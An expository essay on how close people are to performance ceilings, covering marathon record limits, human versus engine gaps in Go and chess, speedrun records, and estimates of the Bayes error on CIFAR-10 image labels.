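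Men have beaten six of these nine limits. As with the sprint, runners' failure to break a limit is weak evidence that it is correct, because a predicted limit of 1:30 would also be unbroken.

Doping complicates the women's results. Ruth Chepngetich of Kenya lowered the record to 2:09:56 in Chicago in October 2024. A year later the Athletics Integrity Unit, which handles athletics doping cases, banned her for three years because a sample from March 2025 contained a diuretic that can hide other drugs. The ban cancelled her results from March 2025 onward but left the earlier record in place. No entry in the table depends on her run, since Kosgei and Assefa had already beaten every women's limit that has been broken.

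### How many records chance alone produces

Some records would fall even if nobody got better, because more attempts mean more chances of an exceptional result. A long run of broken records therefore doesn't by itself show that people are still improving.

Suppose that results are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, and that there are no ties. The latest of n attempts is then exactly as likely as each of the others to be the best, so it sets a record with probability 1/n. The first attempt is always a record, the second is one half of the time, and the hundredth is one in a hundred cases. The expected number of records in 100 attempts is therefore

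1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2,

and the actual number typically differs from this by about 1.9. Further records soon become very rare. Doubling the expected number from 5.2 to 10.4 takes about 18,000 attempts.

This argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Results with a strict upper limit produce just as many records as results without one, so the number of records provides no information about headroom. To learn about a limit, a statistician has to look at the size of the improvements or the spread of the other top results.

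The number of records shows whether conditions have changed. When Joyner wrote his paper, the men's marathon record was 2:06:50, set by Belayneh Dinsamo of Ethiopia in 1988. If the fastest official time of each year from 1988 to 2026 counts as one attempt, chance alone would produce about 4.3 records in these 39 attempts, including the first. Runners set new records in 14 of the 39 years. Under the 1/n rule, the second half of the period, from 2008 onward, should have contained fewer than one record year, but it contained eight.

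A growing number of runners could explain some of this. If the distribution of performances stays the same, the chance that a year contains a record is that year's share of all attempts so far. Men broke the marathon record in about a third of the years after 1988. For growth in numbers alone to produce that rate, the pool of elite runners would have had to grow by half every year, or about five-million-fold over the whole period. So the distribution must have shifted, either because runners improved or because more gifted runners joined.

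*Evolution of world running record performances for men and women* (2024) lists likely reasons for the changes in running records: new training methods, professional careers, the arrival of African runners, better pacing, shoes, and performance-enhancing drugs and the controls on them. All of these violate the simpler extreme-value estimates' assumption that the distribution of performances does not change.

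### What the new shoes changed

In 2017 Nike released the Vaporfly, a racing shoe with a light, springy foam sole and a curved carbon-fibre plate. In laboratory tests, runners used about 4 percent less energy in it than in other racing shoes, which should make them 2 to 3 percent faster. This would save two and a half to three and a half minutes over a men's record marathon. But the tests lasted about five minutes per shoe, and the runners were below the top level.

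Arderiu and de Fondeville looked for the effect in the fastest official times instead. They collected the 100 best times of each year from 2001 to 2019 for men and women in the 10-kilometre road race, the half-marathon and the marathon. Each athlete could appear only once per year at each distance. From the 1,900 times in each of the six groups, they kept the 200 fastest and fitted an extreme-value model with a common γ of about −0.25.

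Unlike the sprint studies, this model allows conditions to change. Fast times can become steadily more frequent, the fastest possible time can improve by a fixed amount each year, and the frequency of fast times can jump in 2018, by which time most elite runners were wearing the new shoes. The researchers attribute the jump to the shoes.

They found a clear effect in every group except the men's half-marathon. In the marathon, the shoes lowered the time that, on average, one performance per year beats. The reduction was about 13 seconds for men (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 19) and 51 seconds for women (50 to 60). The shoes also raised the chance of a new men's marathon record in 2021 by about ten percentage points. The estimated effect on the records themselves was small. Without the new shoes, Kipchoge's 2:01:39 from 2018 would have been equivalent to 2:01:48, and Kosgei's 2:14:04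 to 2:14:17.

Nine seconds is far less than laboratory tests suggest. Studies of elite race results also suggest larger effects, mostly between 0.5 and 3 percent. Part of the difference comes from the structure of the model, which lets the shoes change how many runners beat a high threshold, but not how far beyond it they can go. The model therefore assumes that the fastest possible time is the same with and without the shoes, so the estimated effect must shrink as a performance approaches that time. With only two years of data with the shoes, it is also hard to separate a sudden jump from the steady improvement that was already under way. Because the comparison is between periods, the effects of anything else that changed around 2018 are attributed to the shoes. Arderiu and de Fondeville suggest recording which shoes each athlete wore, which would remove some of these problems.

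Their forecast for men was nevertheless good. They gave a 10 percent chance of an official marathon under two hours before 2025 and a 50 percent chance before 2028, and expected the first one in 2027. Older forecasts put it too late. Significance's *When might we see a marathon world record* extended the trend in annual best times up to 2014 and predicted that the year's best would fall below two hours between 2030 and 2037, though the world record might do so a few years earlier. Angus's 2019 paper estimated that the chance of a sub-two-hour marathon would reach 1 in 10 by May 2032. In 2023, after two more records, he moved this date forward to March 2027, according to Associated Press' *Lowering the marathon mark*. He still didn't expect a time below two hours in London.

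The same model did badly for women. Arderiu and de Fondeville expected Kosgei's record to last about 15 years and gave it a 1 percent chance of falling in 2021. They calculated that the fastest possible women's time would improve by only eight seconds between 2019 and 2025, to 2:12:55, with a confidence interval reaching down to 2:12:06. Assefa ran 2:11:53 in 2023. Up to 2019, women's best times had improved much more slowly than men's, partly because Radcliffe's record was so much faster than other women's times of its era, and the model extrapolated that slower trend. Its success with the men's record may therefore owe a lot to the men's trend happening to continue.

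### The defence that conditions changed

Like the sprint limits, several of the marathon limits apply only to the conditions of their time. Gruisen assumed present knowledge, materials and drug rules, and Berthelot and colleagues qualified their forecast with the words "present conditions prevailing". On this reading, a runner who beats one of these limits in better shoes doesn't refute it.

This defence is legitimate, but it doesn't help every estimate. Gebrselassie ran 2:03:59 nine years before the Vaporfly came out, and Dennis Kimetto of Kenya ran 2:02:57 in 2014, beating the limit set by Einmahl and Magnus by 69 seconds in ordinary racing shoes. Someone defending that limit would have to point to gradual changes in training, pacing or the pool of runners. Such changes happen in every decade, so a limit that excludes them applies only to the time it is calculated.

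Whether Gruisen's limits failed depends on how much the shoes helped. If they made Kosgei 1 percent faster, she would have run about 2:15:24 without them, slightly slower than the women's limit of 2:15:17. If Arderiu and de Fondeville's correction of 13 seconds is right, she would still have beaten the limit by a minute. So even with a known change of equipment and a large amount of data, it isn't clear whether the estimate failed.

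The two-hour barrier also shows how much the rules matter. In October 2019 Kipchoge ran 1:59:40 in Vienna, but the time did not count as a record. Organisers provided a rotating group of pacemakers to shield him from the wind, and, as SBS reports, the event did not follow the standard rules on pacing and drinks. Arderiu and de Fondeville estimated the fastest possible official time that year at 1:59:43, three seconds slower than Kipchoge's run. Less than seven years later, Sawe ran ten seconds faster than Kipchoge had, with none of this help.

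The condition makes these estimates much less useful as forecasts. "Nobody will run faster than 2:04:06 under present conditions" is a statement about the present. To turn it into a prediction for 2026, a forecaster also needs to know how likely conditions are to stay the same for 20 years and how much a change would matter, and the race results provide neither estimate. People may also decide what counts as a change only after someone has beaten the limit, in which case no result could prove the limit wrong. A forecaster could avoid this by listing the excluded changes in advance, such as a new type of sole or a different pacing rule.

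Arderiu and de Fondeville instead let the limit change over time. In their model, the fastest possible men's marathon time falls by about 15 seconds every year. This improves short-term forecasts, but the model gives no permanent limit. If the trend continued, the fastest possible time would drop below 1:50 before 2060 and keep falling.

Angus's limit has moved too, although his model treats it as fixed. 220 Triathlon's *How likely was Sabastian Sawe’s world record at the London Marathon* reports that the limit fell from 1:58:05 in 2019 to 1:55:40 in 2023, and to about 1:54 once he had included Sawe's run. The record fell by a little over two minutes in this period and the estimated limit by about four, so the gap between them grew from three and a half minutes to five and a half. Monash University's *Stopwatch set for milestone marathon in 2032* had reported that the original model matched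 66 years of men's records to within 1 percent on average, or about 70 seconds, but this close fit evidently did little to determine the limit.

### Limits from physiology

Joyner, a physician at the Mayo Clinic, multiplied three quantities that laboratories can measure instead of using a list of records. The first is maximal oxygen uptake, the most oxygen a runner can use, in millilitres per minute for each kilogram of body weight. The second is the share of this maximum that the runner can sustain before lactate builds up in the blood. The third is running economy, the speed a runner gets from a given amount of oxygen.

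Joyner took low, average and high values for maximal oxygen uptake, the share of it a runner can sustain, and running economy from studies of highly trained runners. The ideal runner has a maximal oxygen uptake of 84 ml/kg/min and can sustain 85 percent of it, or 71.4 ml/kg/min. With the best running economy, this is enough to run 23.6 km/h on a treadmill. Joyner then reduced this speed by about 10 percent, with 7 to 8 percent for wind resistance and 2 to 3 percent because running at the same speed takes more and more oxygen over two hours. At the resulting speed of 21.46 km/h, a marathon takes 1:57:58.

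This estimate was almost nine minutes faster than the 1991 record, and Sawe has since come within 92 seconds of it. No statistical estimate in the table has stood unbroken for nearly as long. Of those made before 2017, only Denny's allowed for a men's time under two hours, and only at the very edge of its range.

The precise figure deserves less credit, because the correction for wind and oxygen use is rough. Each percentage point of correction changes the limit by about 64 seconds. With a correction of 12 percent instead of 10, the limit would have been 2:00:06, and Sawe would have beaten it. With no correction, it would have been 1:47:13, which Joyner called unrealistically low. He also mentioned anecdotal reports of runners who could sustain 90 percent of their maximum. Using that percentage in his formula lowers the limit to about 1:52.

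Joyner thought that either much faster marathons were possible or his model was missing something, such as fatigue in the nerves that drive the muscles, and he did not present 1:57:58 as a firm barrier. It was also unclear whether one person could have all three exceptional values. If each occurred in one person in a thousand, independently of the others, only one in a billion would have all three. High oxygen uptake might also go with poor running economy, which would make the combination even rarer.

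Angus's first limit, 1:58:05, was seven seconds away from Joyner's, which came from entirely different data. Outside magazine called the two strikingly similar, but the agreement was probably a coincidence, because Angus's figure depended on his choice of 1-in-10 odds and has since changed by four minutes.

Physiological models identify what would have to change for runners to get faster, which is a more important advantage than having one predicted limit still unbroken. *A minimal power model for human running performance* (2018) described two ways a man could run a marathon in just under two hours. He could improve his long-distance endurance by 16 percent over the level implied by the records of the time, which seemed unrealistic in the near future. Or he could run 1.3 percent faster at his maximal oxygen uptake, which seemed feasible. That would take only about 1 percent better running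 economy, which is what the new shoes improve.

A physiologist can therefore revise a limit as soon as a laboratory has tested a new shoe, whereas a statistician has to wait for race results. If the shoes make the ideal runner 2 to 3 percent faster, Joyner's limit falls to between 1:54:30 and 1:55:40. This revised limit assumes that the best runners benefit as much as the runners in the laboratory and nobody designs a better shoe.

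## Chess, Go and speedruns, where machines measured the gap

Nobody knows how far Sawe was from the fastest possible marathon, because no faster kind of runner exists to race against him. Chess and Go players have had stronger computer opponents for years. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, in 2016. Such programs, called engines, have improved a great deal since. Their lead over the best people is headroom that already existed when people held every record. The full headroom is larger, because engines make mistakes too. Perfect play, which secures the best possible result against any opponent, exists in both games, but the games are far too complex for anyone to have worked it out.

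### How many stones a Go professional would need

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. To make the game even, a weaker player can place two or more stones before the opponent's first move. The number of stones needed measures the difference in strength, and one amateur rank corresponds to about one stone.

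Long before engines played well, Go players wondered how many handicap stones the best professionals would need against a perfect player, whom they called God. Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO* reports that most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals, and that one professional would not bet his life on such a game with fewer than four stones. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, by the forum user BobMyers (2005), tries to calculate the gap instead. Commentators on professional games often find a move that would have won the game for the loser. If they can do this for half of all lost games, a player who made the commentators' moves would beat an equal opponent 75 percent of the time. Myers assumed that one stone of extra strength wins 67 percent of games and two stones 83 percent, so the commentators' analysis was about 1.5 stones stronger than the players. He then guessed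 that God's lead over the players was three times as large, or 4.5 stones.

Another forum user, who had watched professional commentary on Japanese television for a year and a half, doubted that the commentators found clear wins that often. The factor of three is also arbitrary, because people can't count mistakes that no human can see. But the calculation starts from errors in the games, unlike the sprint and marathon estimates, which start from how the best performers compare with each other.

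A match in Seoul tested these guesses in July 2026. Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap in three games against KataGo, a free engine created by the programmer David Wu. Shin resigned the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed about the match by the game designer Frank Lantz in *go lives*, values the handicap at about 18 points. Part of this comes from the second stone, and part from reducing White's compensation for moving second, since KataGo received only half a point instead of the usual 7.5 or so.

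Two stones were therefore enough for Shin, but most professionals would need more. According to Morse, the engine FineArt wins about 90 percent of its casual online games against professionals given two stones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* reports that Lee Sedol, who has played engines since retiring, also lost with a two-stone handicap.

Shin's distance from perfect play also includes KataGo's own, which Morse thinks is less than one stone (about 14 points) and perhaps only 7 or 8 points. That puts Shin two to three stones below perfect play, close to the old estimate of three. The estimates also roughly agree in points. According to the forum discussion *KataGo : How many stones ?* (2020), professionals at the time of *EZ-GO* valued a handicap stone at about 10 points, which players now consider too low. Three stones then meant 30 points, and Shin's 18-point gap to KataGo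 plus Morse's 7 to 14 points makes 25 to 32.

The agreement is partly luck, because Shin is much stronger than the professionals Wilcox had in mind. Morse considers him the strongest human player ever, and Shin learned from engines. In the second game he chose the "flying knife", a long and difficult opening sequence that fills a corner of the board. KataGo's search treats such a sequence as a hard problem for the opponent, but Shin had memorized the right answers while studying with KataGo. A champion from the 1990s could not have studied this way and would probably have needed at least three stones against the same engine.

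The terms also favoured Shin. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) says he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns. Morse believes the organisers had also switched off or toned down the settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games. In *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, 김 (2026) reports that Shin said he had not beaten AI but was convinced he had narrowed the gap.

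The third game shows how the best players lose points. Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so he gave up about 7 points over roughly 110 moves, or 0.06 points per move. Morse found no move he would call a mistake. Some of the loss was deliberate, because Shin traded points for simpler positions, and the rest came from tiny misjudgements. In Morse's opinion, Shin calculated sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo in this match, but the engine was far better at judging which of two good positions was worth slightly more. Myers's commentators would have missed most of these losses, since they could only count errors that a strong human recognizes.

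Scores can bunch together far below the ceiling, as in the lamp game, and engines that learn in similar ways can share blind spots. This weakens Morse's case that KataGo is nearly perfect, which rests on how narrowly the top engines beat each other and how little KataGo can gain against itself. A few years ago the researcher Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for such blind spots, and it found that KataGo badly misjudged certain positions in which one group of stones encircles another. Ordinary players could exploit the same flaw. KataGo's developers have since trained it on these positions, but Morse expects many subtler errors to remain.

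### Chess ratings and draws

Chess players usually measure strength with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If the difference is d points, the expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 rating points predicts a score of 64 percent, 200 points predict 76 percent, and 400 points predict 91 percent. After each game, players who did better than predicted gain points and their opponents lose points.

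The highest chess rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen of Norway in 2014. The best engines are rated around 3600. A gap of about 720 points means that Carlsen at his peak would score 1.6 percent against them, or roughly one draw in 30 games. The true figure could differ somewhat because engines get their ratings mainly from games against other engines, so the two scales match only approximately.

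We can't tell from this large gap how good either side is in absolute terms. Alexander points out in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that people could be 99 percent of the way to optimal chess and engines 99.9 percent, and the engines might still win every game. Elo ratings are based only on who beats whom, so if mistakes are rare but decisive, a small difference in accuracy produces a large difference in rating.

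A high draw rate does not show that players are close to perfect, even though most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. In the 2018 World Championship, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana of the United States drew all 12 games at the normal time limit, yet either would have lost almost every game against a good engine. Two equal players can draw because neither makes mistakes, because their mistakes cancel, or because neither is good enough to exploit the other's. A player can also make small errors and still draw, since a slight advantage is often not enough to win.

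Top engines now draw nearly every game against each other from the normal starting position, so engine tournament organisers start games from lopsided positions to get more decisive results. The draws from the normal position are better evidence of near-perfect play than the draws of 2018, because no known opponent regularly beats these engines. But this evidence still has the same flaw as the close results between Go engines.

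Frequent draws also limit how far ratings can rise. Suppose a perfect player met today's best engine, won 10 percent of the games and drew the rest. Its score would be 55 percent, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo points. The perfect player could be far better at finding the best move in difficult positions and still gain few rating points, because the engine would draw most of the games.

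### Playing a machine with an extra pawn

Handicaps measure the gap in chess more directly than ratings do. The stronger side starts without one or more pieces, and players traditionally count a knight as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Alexander writes that when machines first overtook people, a handicap of one pawn put people ahead again. By August 2026, he says, the handicap needed had grown to 2.4 pawns. The third pawn is taking somewhat longer than the first two, but he thinks it is too early to say progress is levelling off.

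Individual matches fit this trend only loosely. In 2007 the engine Rybka gave the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest an extra pawn in each of eight games and won 5½–2½. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it started every game without a knight. Since then, special versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting a knight down. A knight is traditionally counted as three pawns, which is more than Alexander's 2.4, although people make more mistakes in fast games.

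Leela succeeded partly because it plays better chess and partly because its special versions learned to play moves that are theoretically worse but hard for a weaker opponent to meet. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. When it starts a knight down, it rates its position as lost and chooses moves that would lose slowly against perfect defence, even if a person could answer them easily. KataGo has a similar handicap mode, which learned by playing with a large search budget against copies of itself that had a small one. If the organisers had switched it on fully against Shin, two stones might not have been enough.

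A handicap match therefore measures both how far people are from perfect play and how well a particular engine exploits human weaknesses. A perfect player that assumed perfect replies could do worse at knight odds than an imperfect engine built to exploit human mistakes. This makes the largest possible handicap hard to estimate. Alexander rounds the current figure up to three pawns and calls it a minimum for the gap between top human play and perfect play. He also got an estimate from the AI model Fable that the best possible play would probably level off at three to five pawns, but he could not follow the explanation.

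He also compares the gap with the differences between people, estimating that three pawns is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. In Go, two stones is traditionally about the gap between the highest and lowest professional ranks, so Shin's distance from KataGo was no larger than the range among professionals. By this measure, people had more room to improve in chess than in Go, although Go had long been the harder game for computers.

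### What a fit to human ratings would have predicted

There appears to be no published extreme-value estimate of the highest possible chess rating, but ratings above 2800 allow a rough one. About 15 people have ever reached 2800. Their best ratings exceed it by about 25 points on average, and nobody has reached 2900. If γ were −0.20, as Einmahl and He found for male sprinters, that average excess would imply a limit of about 2950.

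The result hardly depends on that choice of γ. Even if the tail is exponential, with no upper limit, an average excess of 25 points gives a player who has reached 2800 a chance of e^(−32), less than one in a trillion, of also reaching 3600. A statistician looking only at human ratings would have had good reason to call a rating of 3600 impossible.

An estimate of 2950 may well be right for the human endpoint, but it is far too low for the performance ceiling, because engines are already some 650 points above it. Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents and have drifted over the decades, so Bobby Fischer's rating of 2785 in 1972 may not mean the same as 2785 today.

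The Go professionals did much better by guessing. They had studied thousands of games and knew how often later analysis improved on their moves, so they had some evidence about moves that nobody had made. A list of ratings contains no such evidence. But one second-hand report of their opinions does not show that experts in general can judge their distance from perfection, and nobody would repeat the story if the estimate had been badly wrong.

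### Video games played frame by frame

Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Many games also have tool-assisted runs, whose makers slow the game down or stop it after every frame, usually a sixtieth of a second, choose which buttons to press, and go back to an earlier point whenever something goes wrong. A computer then feeds the resulting list of button presses into the game at normal speed. The rules of the game are the same as for someone playing in real time, but the makers have months to work, unlimited attempts and, in effect, perfect reflexes.

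The gap varies widely between games. In September 2023 the American player Niftski finished *Super Mario Bros.* in 4 minutes 54.631 seconds, less than a second slower than the best tool-assisted run. The gap is this small partly because, in most levels, the game checks only every 21 frames whether to load the next level, so a player who finishes a few frames late often loses no time. The gap is larger in *Super Mario 64*, where the best human times for collecting all 120 stars are around an hour and 35 minutes, while a tool-assisted run from 2012 takes less than an hour and 21 minutes.

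Human records in both games now tend to improve by a small fraction of the total time, but players are close to the limit in *Super Mario Bros.* and about 15 percent away from it in *Super Mario 64*. Small improvements alone therefore don't show that players are near the limit. Tool-assisted runs are not perfect either, since their makers still find faster routes. They also raise the human endpoint, because players learn from them as Shin learned from KataGo. The flagpole glitch in *Super Mario Bros.*, which skips part of the animation at the end of a level, was once a trick for tool-assisted runs, and record holders now perform it by hand.

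In *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, and Ege Erdil found that improvements in speedrunning records shrink according to a power law, falling by a constant factor each time the number of records doubles. They combined data from many games so that data from other games could inform the estimates for games with few records. Their forecasts were more accurate than predicting no change, a baseline that is hard to beat over a period as short as a month.

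Forecasting the next record is much easier than estimating the limit. Suppose the n-th improvement is proportional to 1/n^a. If a is 1 or less, the improvements add up to infinity, which is impossible for a game that takes a finite time, so the pattern must eventually break. The first 100 improvements make up 92 percent of the total if a is 1.5, but only 40 percent if a is 1.1. A small error in the exponent would therefore barely affect next month's forecast but could change the estimated remaining improvement several times over. The pattern also assumes that players keep finding improvements in the same way, and human records don't show what somebody could do by choosing every button press in advance.

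### Whether games are a special case

Some readers of a draft of Alexander's essay objected to using chess as a guide to forecasting. Chess has exact rules and very little noise, and an engine can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each immediately. An AI system that forecasts wars has none of these advantages. Alexander agrees that this makes a superhuman forecaster harder to build, but replies that it does not affect how close people are to the optimum. Chess players in 1990 would have been just as far from perfect play if nobody had invented the computer.

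He is right about self-play, which is a way of training a machine and doesn't change the best possible move. But the lack of noise does matter, because noise affects the ceiling itself. Both chess players see the whole board, and there are no dice, so any departure from perfect play is the player's own error. In forecasting, some of the shortfall from a perfect score is irreducible error, and we can't estimate how much from an engine's lead over Carlsen.

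## Image labelling and the estimation of unavoidable error

Machine-learning researchers have tried to measure irreducible error directly in classification, where a program sorts items such as photographs into categories. They call this error the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given distribution of inputs and labels. If they knew it, they would know the performance ceiling without first having to find a better performer.

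Suppose a classifier has to decide whether photos show an animal or a vehicle, and η is the true probability that a given photo shows an animal. The best possible classifier always picks the more likely label, so it is wrong with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is smaller. The Bayes error is the average of this over all photos:

E[min(η, 1 − η)].

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of photo, with η equal to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0. The best classifier is wrong on them with probability 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0 respectively. The Bayes error is the average of these, 0.175, so the ceiling is 82.5 percent correct.

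Like any irreducible error, the Bayes error depends on the information available. If the photos in the third group had captions that made clear what they showed, η would be 0 or 1 for each of them, and the Bayes error would fall to 0.075. Removing information from the input can raise the Bayes error but cannot lower it.

The formula is simple, but nobody knows η for real photos.

### Estimates from one label per item

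Most datasets give each item a single label. A photo labelled "animal" could have an η of 1.0 or 0.6, and the label doesn't show which.

The oldest way around this is to use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each item the label of the most similar other item in the dataset. With enough data the two items are almost identical and have almost the same η, so their labels differ with probability 2η(1 − η). For the four kinds of photo this probability is 0.18, 0.32, 0.48 and 0, or 0.245 on average. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with unlimited data and an η that changes smoothly from one input to the next, the classifier's error rate is at least the Bayes error R and at most 2R(1 − R). A researcher who measured an error rate of 24.5 percent could therefore conclude that the Bayes error was between 14.3 and 24.5 percent.

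Real photos are rarely similar enough for a researcher to estimate label noise by comparing the labels of the closest matches. Even a tiny colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and its nearest match among 50,000 such photos may show something else. The labels then differ because the photos differ, and the researcher mistakes the difference for noise.

More sophisticated methods can reduce the problem but can't remove it. In *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved that no estimator based on single labels approaches the Bayes error at a guaranteed rate for every distribution. For any chosen rate, there is a distribution on which the estimator's average error is larger than that rate allows at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

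To see why, suppose a company wants to predict which of its million customers will accept an offer, knowing only their customer numbers. If every customer has a fixed answer, half of them yes and half no, the Bayes error is zero, because a predictor that knew all the answers would never be wrong. If every customer instead flips a fair coin each time, the Bayes error is 50 percent. A hundred randomly chosen answers look the same in both cases unless the same customer appears twice, which has a chance of about 0.5 percent. A much larger sample would distinguish the two cases, but it would be too small for a company with a trillion customers.

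Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, state the same kind of limit for the lowest possible mean squared error, which for yes-or-no outcomes is the best possible Brier score. They also study two estimators for cases where the quantity to be predicted can't change abruptly between similar inputs. So an estimate from single labels always depends on an assumption about how similar cases behave. That assumption is reasonable for some measurements, but not for customer numbers.

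### Asking many people about each image

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, estimate the Bayes error from soft labels, without comparing items. A soft label gives the probability of a yes instead of a yes-or-no answer. If each soft label equals η, the researcher takes the smaller of η and 1 − η for each item and averages the results. With 10,000 items, this estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error at least 95 percent of the time. The method doesn't require the images, so a hospital could estimate how accurate a diagnosis can be from its doctors' stated confidence, without releasing any patient records.

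They tested this on simulated data, for which they could calculate the Bayes error. Their estimate was fairly accurate with few samples, while a neural network needed far more before its error rate came close to the Bayes error. Using the network's predicted probabilities as soft labels usually made the estimate too low, because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

The impossibility proof doesn't apply here because it concerns single labels. In the company example, collecting a soft label is like asking the same customer many times. But nobody can observe the true η of a photo, so Ishida and colleagues use the share of annotators who chose a label instead.

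Having few annotators biases the estimate downwards. A photo with an η of 0.5 should contribute 0.5 to the average. With one annotator, the share of votes for either label is always 0 or 1, so the photo contributes nothing. Two annotators agree half the time, so the average contribution is 0.25. With 50 annotators it is about 0.44, because chance makes their votes slightly uneven. For a photo with an η of 0.9, the bias with 50 annotators is tiny because the majority is almost never wrong.

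Ishida and colleagues show that the bias would disappear if the researcher knew which label was truly more likely for each photo and averaged the share of votes for the other label. However, anyone who knew the more likely label for every photo would already have the best possible classifier.

In *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) calculated how large the bias can be. It shrinks in proportion to the number of annotators for clear photos, but only in proportion to the square root of that number for photos that divide people evenly. They applied this to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos, after merging its ten categories into two, animals and vehicles. With about 50 labels per photo, the bias lowers the estimate by at most 0.276 percentage points. The original guarantee allowed for a bias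 of more than 40 percentage points, which is nearly the highest Bayes error possible with two labels.

The new bound is still too loose for measuring a very small Bayes error. To calculate the bound, Ushio and colleagues assumed that the Bayes error was no higher than 0.05 percent, the error rate of a good neural network on these photos. The possible bias is more than five times that figure.

### The network that beat the estimated limit

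The 50 labels per photo came from CIFAR-10H, a 2019 project that asked people to classify the 10,000 photos in the CIFAR-10 test set. Ishida and colleagues divided the ten categories into two groups in four different ways, used the labels to estimate the Bayes error for each division, and compared it with the error rates of four neural networks. The best network, the Vision Transformer, made fewer errors than the estimated minimum in all four comparisons. When separating animals from vehicles, it misclassified five of the 10,000 photos, an error rate of 0.05 percent.

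No classifier can beat the true Bayes error, except by luck on a limited test set. Having few annotators couldn't explain the result either, since it makes the estimate too low rather than too high.

Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network's score was misleading. About 3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test photos duplicate or nearly duplicate photos in the training set, so a network can label them correctly from memory. The researchers therefore tested the network on a version of the test set with those photos replaced, and it did slightly worse. They also tested it on entirely new photos, which other researchers had collected to resemble the original test set as closely as possible. The network did much worse on these, but its error rate was still below the estimated Bayes error.

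The problem was how people had labelled the photos. CIFAR-10's creators searched the internet for terms such as "frog" and "truck", shrank the photos they found to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people to remove mislabelled ones. Each label therefore came mainly from the search that found the full-size photo. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken photo and had to choose one of ten categories. They were often unsure, and their disagreement made η look closer to 0.5 than it was.

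Very little disagreement is enough to cause this failure. If one of 50 annotators chooses the wrong group, that photo adds 2 percent to the sum. The estimate therefore exceeds the network's 0.05 percent if more than one photo in 40 has a single dissenting vote, and careless clicking alone could produce that many.

The Vision Transformer also received only the shrunken photos. Its five mistakes show that the pixels still contained nearly all the information needed to recover the label, even though people couldn't fully use it. With these labels, the formula gives the rate at which a randomly chosen annotator disagrees with the majority. That rate reflects human eyesight and attention, and would have been just as high if the photos had fully determined their labels.

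In the lamp game, this would be like showing the digits to 50 players and estimating the irreducible error from how often their guesses differ, instead of watching the lamp. Players given two seconds would disagree often, but their disagreement would provide no information about the hidden switch. Disagreement among forecasters is an equally poor measure of how random world events are.

A further test by Ishida and colleagues supports this explanation. They replaced each photo's original label with the answer of one randomly chosen annotator, and repeated this 20 times. Under this scoring, if 80 percent of people call a photo a cat, a network that always labels it a cat is wrong 20 percent of the time. The Vision Transformer's error rate then equalled or slightly exceeded the estimated Bayes error. The estimate had been roughly correct for a different task, predicting what a random person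 would say about a shrunken photo, and the network had almost no room to improve on that task.

Estimates of the Bayes error based on human disagreement can also be too low. Suppose a photo shows a speck in the sky that is equally likely to be a bird or an aeroplane, with nothing to indicate which. If all 50 annotators say "aeroplane", the formula treats the photo as perfectly predictable, although every classifier will mislabel about half of such photos. The estimate is therefore not a reliable lower or upper bound on the Bayes error.

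### Why calibrated labels can still mislead

The annotators were too unsure, so Ushio and colleagues correct their probabilities with isotonic calibration. This method requires one correct label for each item in addition to the soft label. The researcher sorts the items by soft label, then replaces the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the correct labels.

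In the following example, six photos are sorted by the share of annotators who said "animal".

| Share who said "animal" | Correct label | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Vehicle | 0 |
| 0.30 | Vehicle | 0 |
| 0.45 | Animal | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | Vehicle | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | Animal | 1 |
| 0.95 | Animal | 1 |

The third and fourth photos are in the wrong order, so the method assigns both of them their average, 0.5. The estimated Bayes error is 27 percent using the raw shares and 17 percent using the calibrated probabilities. With only six photos the result is mostly due to chance, but with thousands the same procedure can correct for annotators who are consistently too cautious or too confident.

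Ushio and colleagues proved that this estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of photos grows, provided that a photo with a higher η always gets a higher soft label, even if the soft labels are badly wrong. The proven upper bound on the estimate's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of photos, so halving it takes eight times as many. If the soft labels also contain random noise, for example because each comes from only 50 votes, some error can remain however many photos there are.

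The ranking assumption is much weaker than assuming that the annotators' probabilities are correct, but it still requires two photos with the same soft label to have the same η. If people split evenly between "deer" and "truck" on both a blurry photo of a deer and a blurry photo of a truck, but the pixels are enough to identify each, then η is 1 for the deer and 0 for the truck. No correction based on the soft labels alone can separate them. The assumption therefore fails where a machine can use information that people miss, which is where there is the most headroom.

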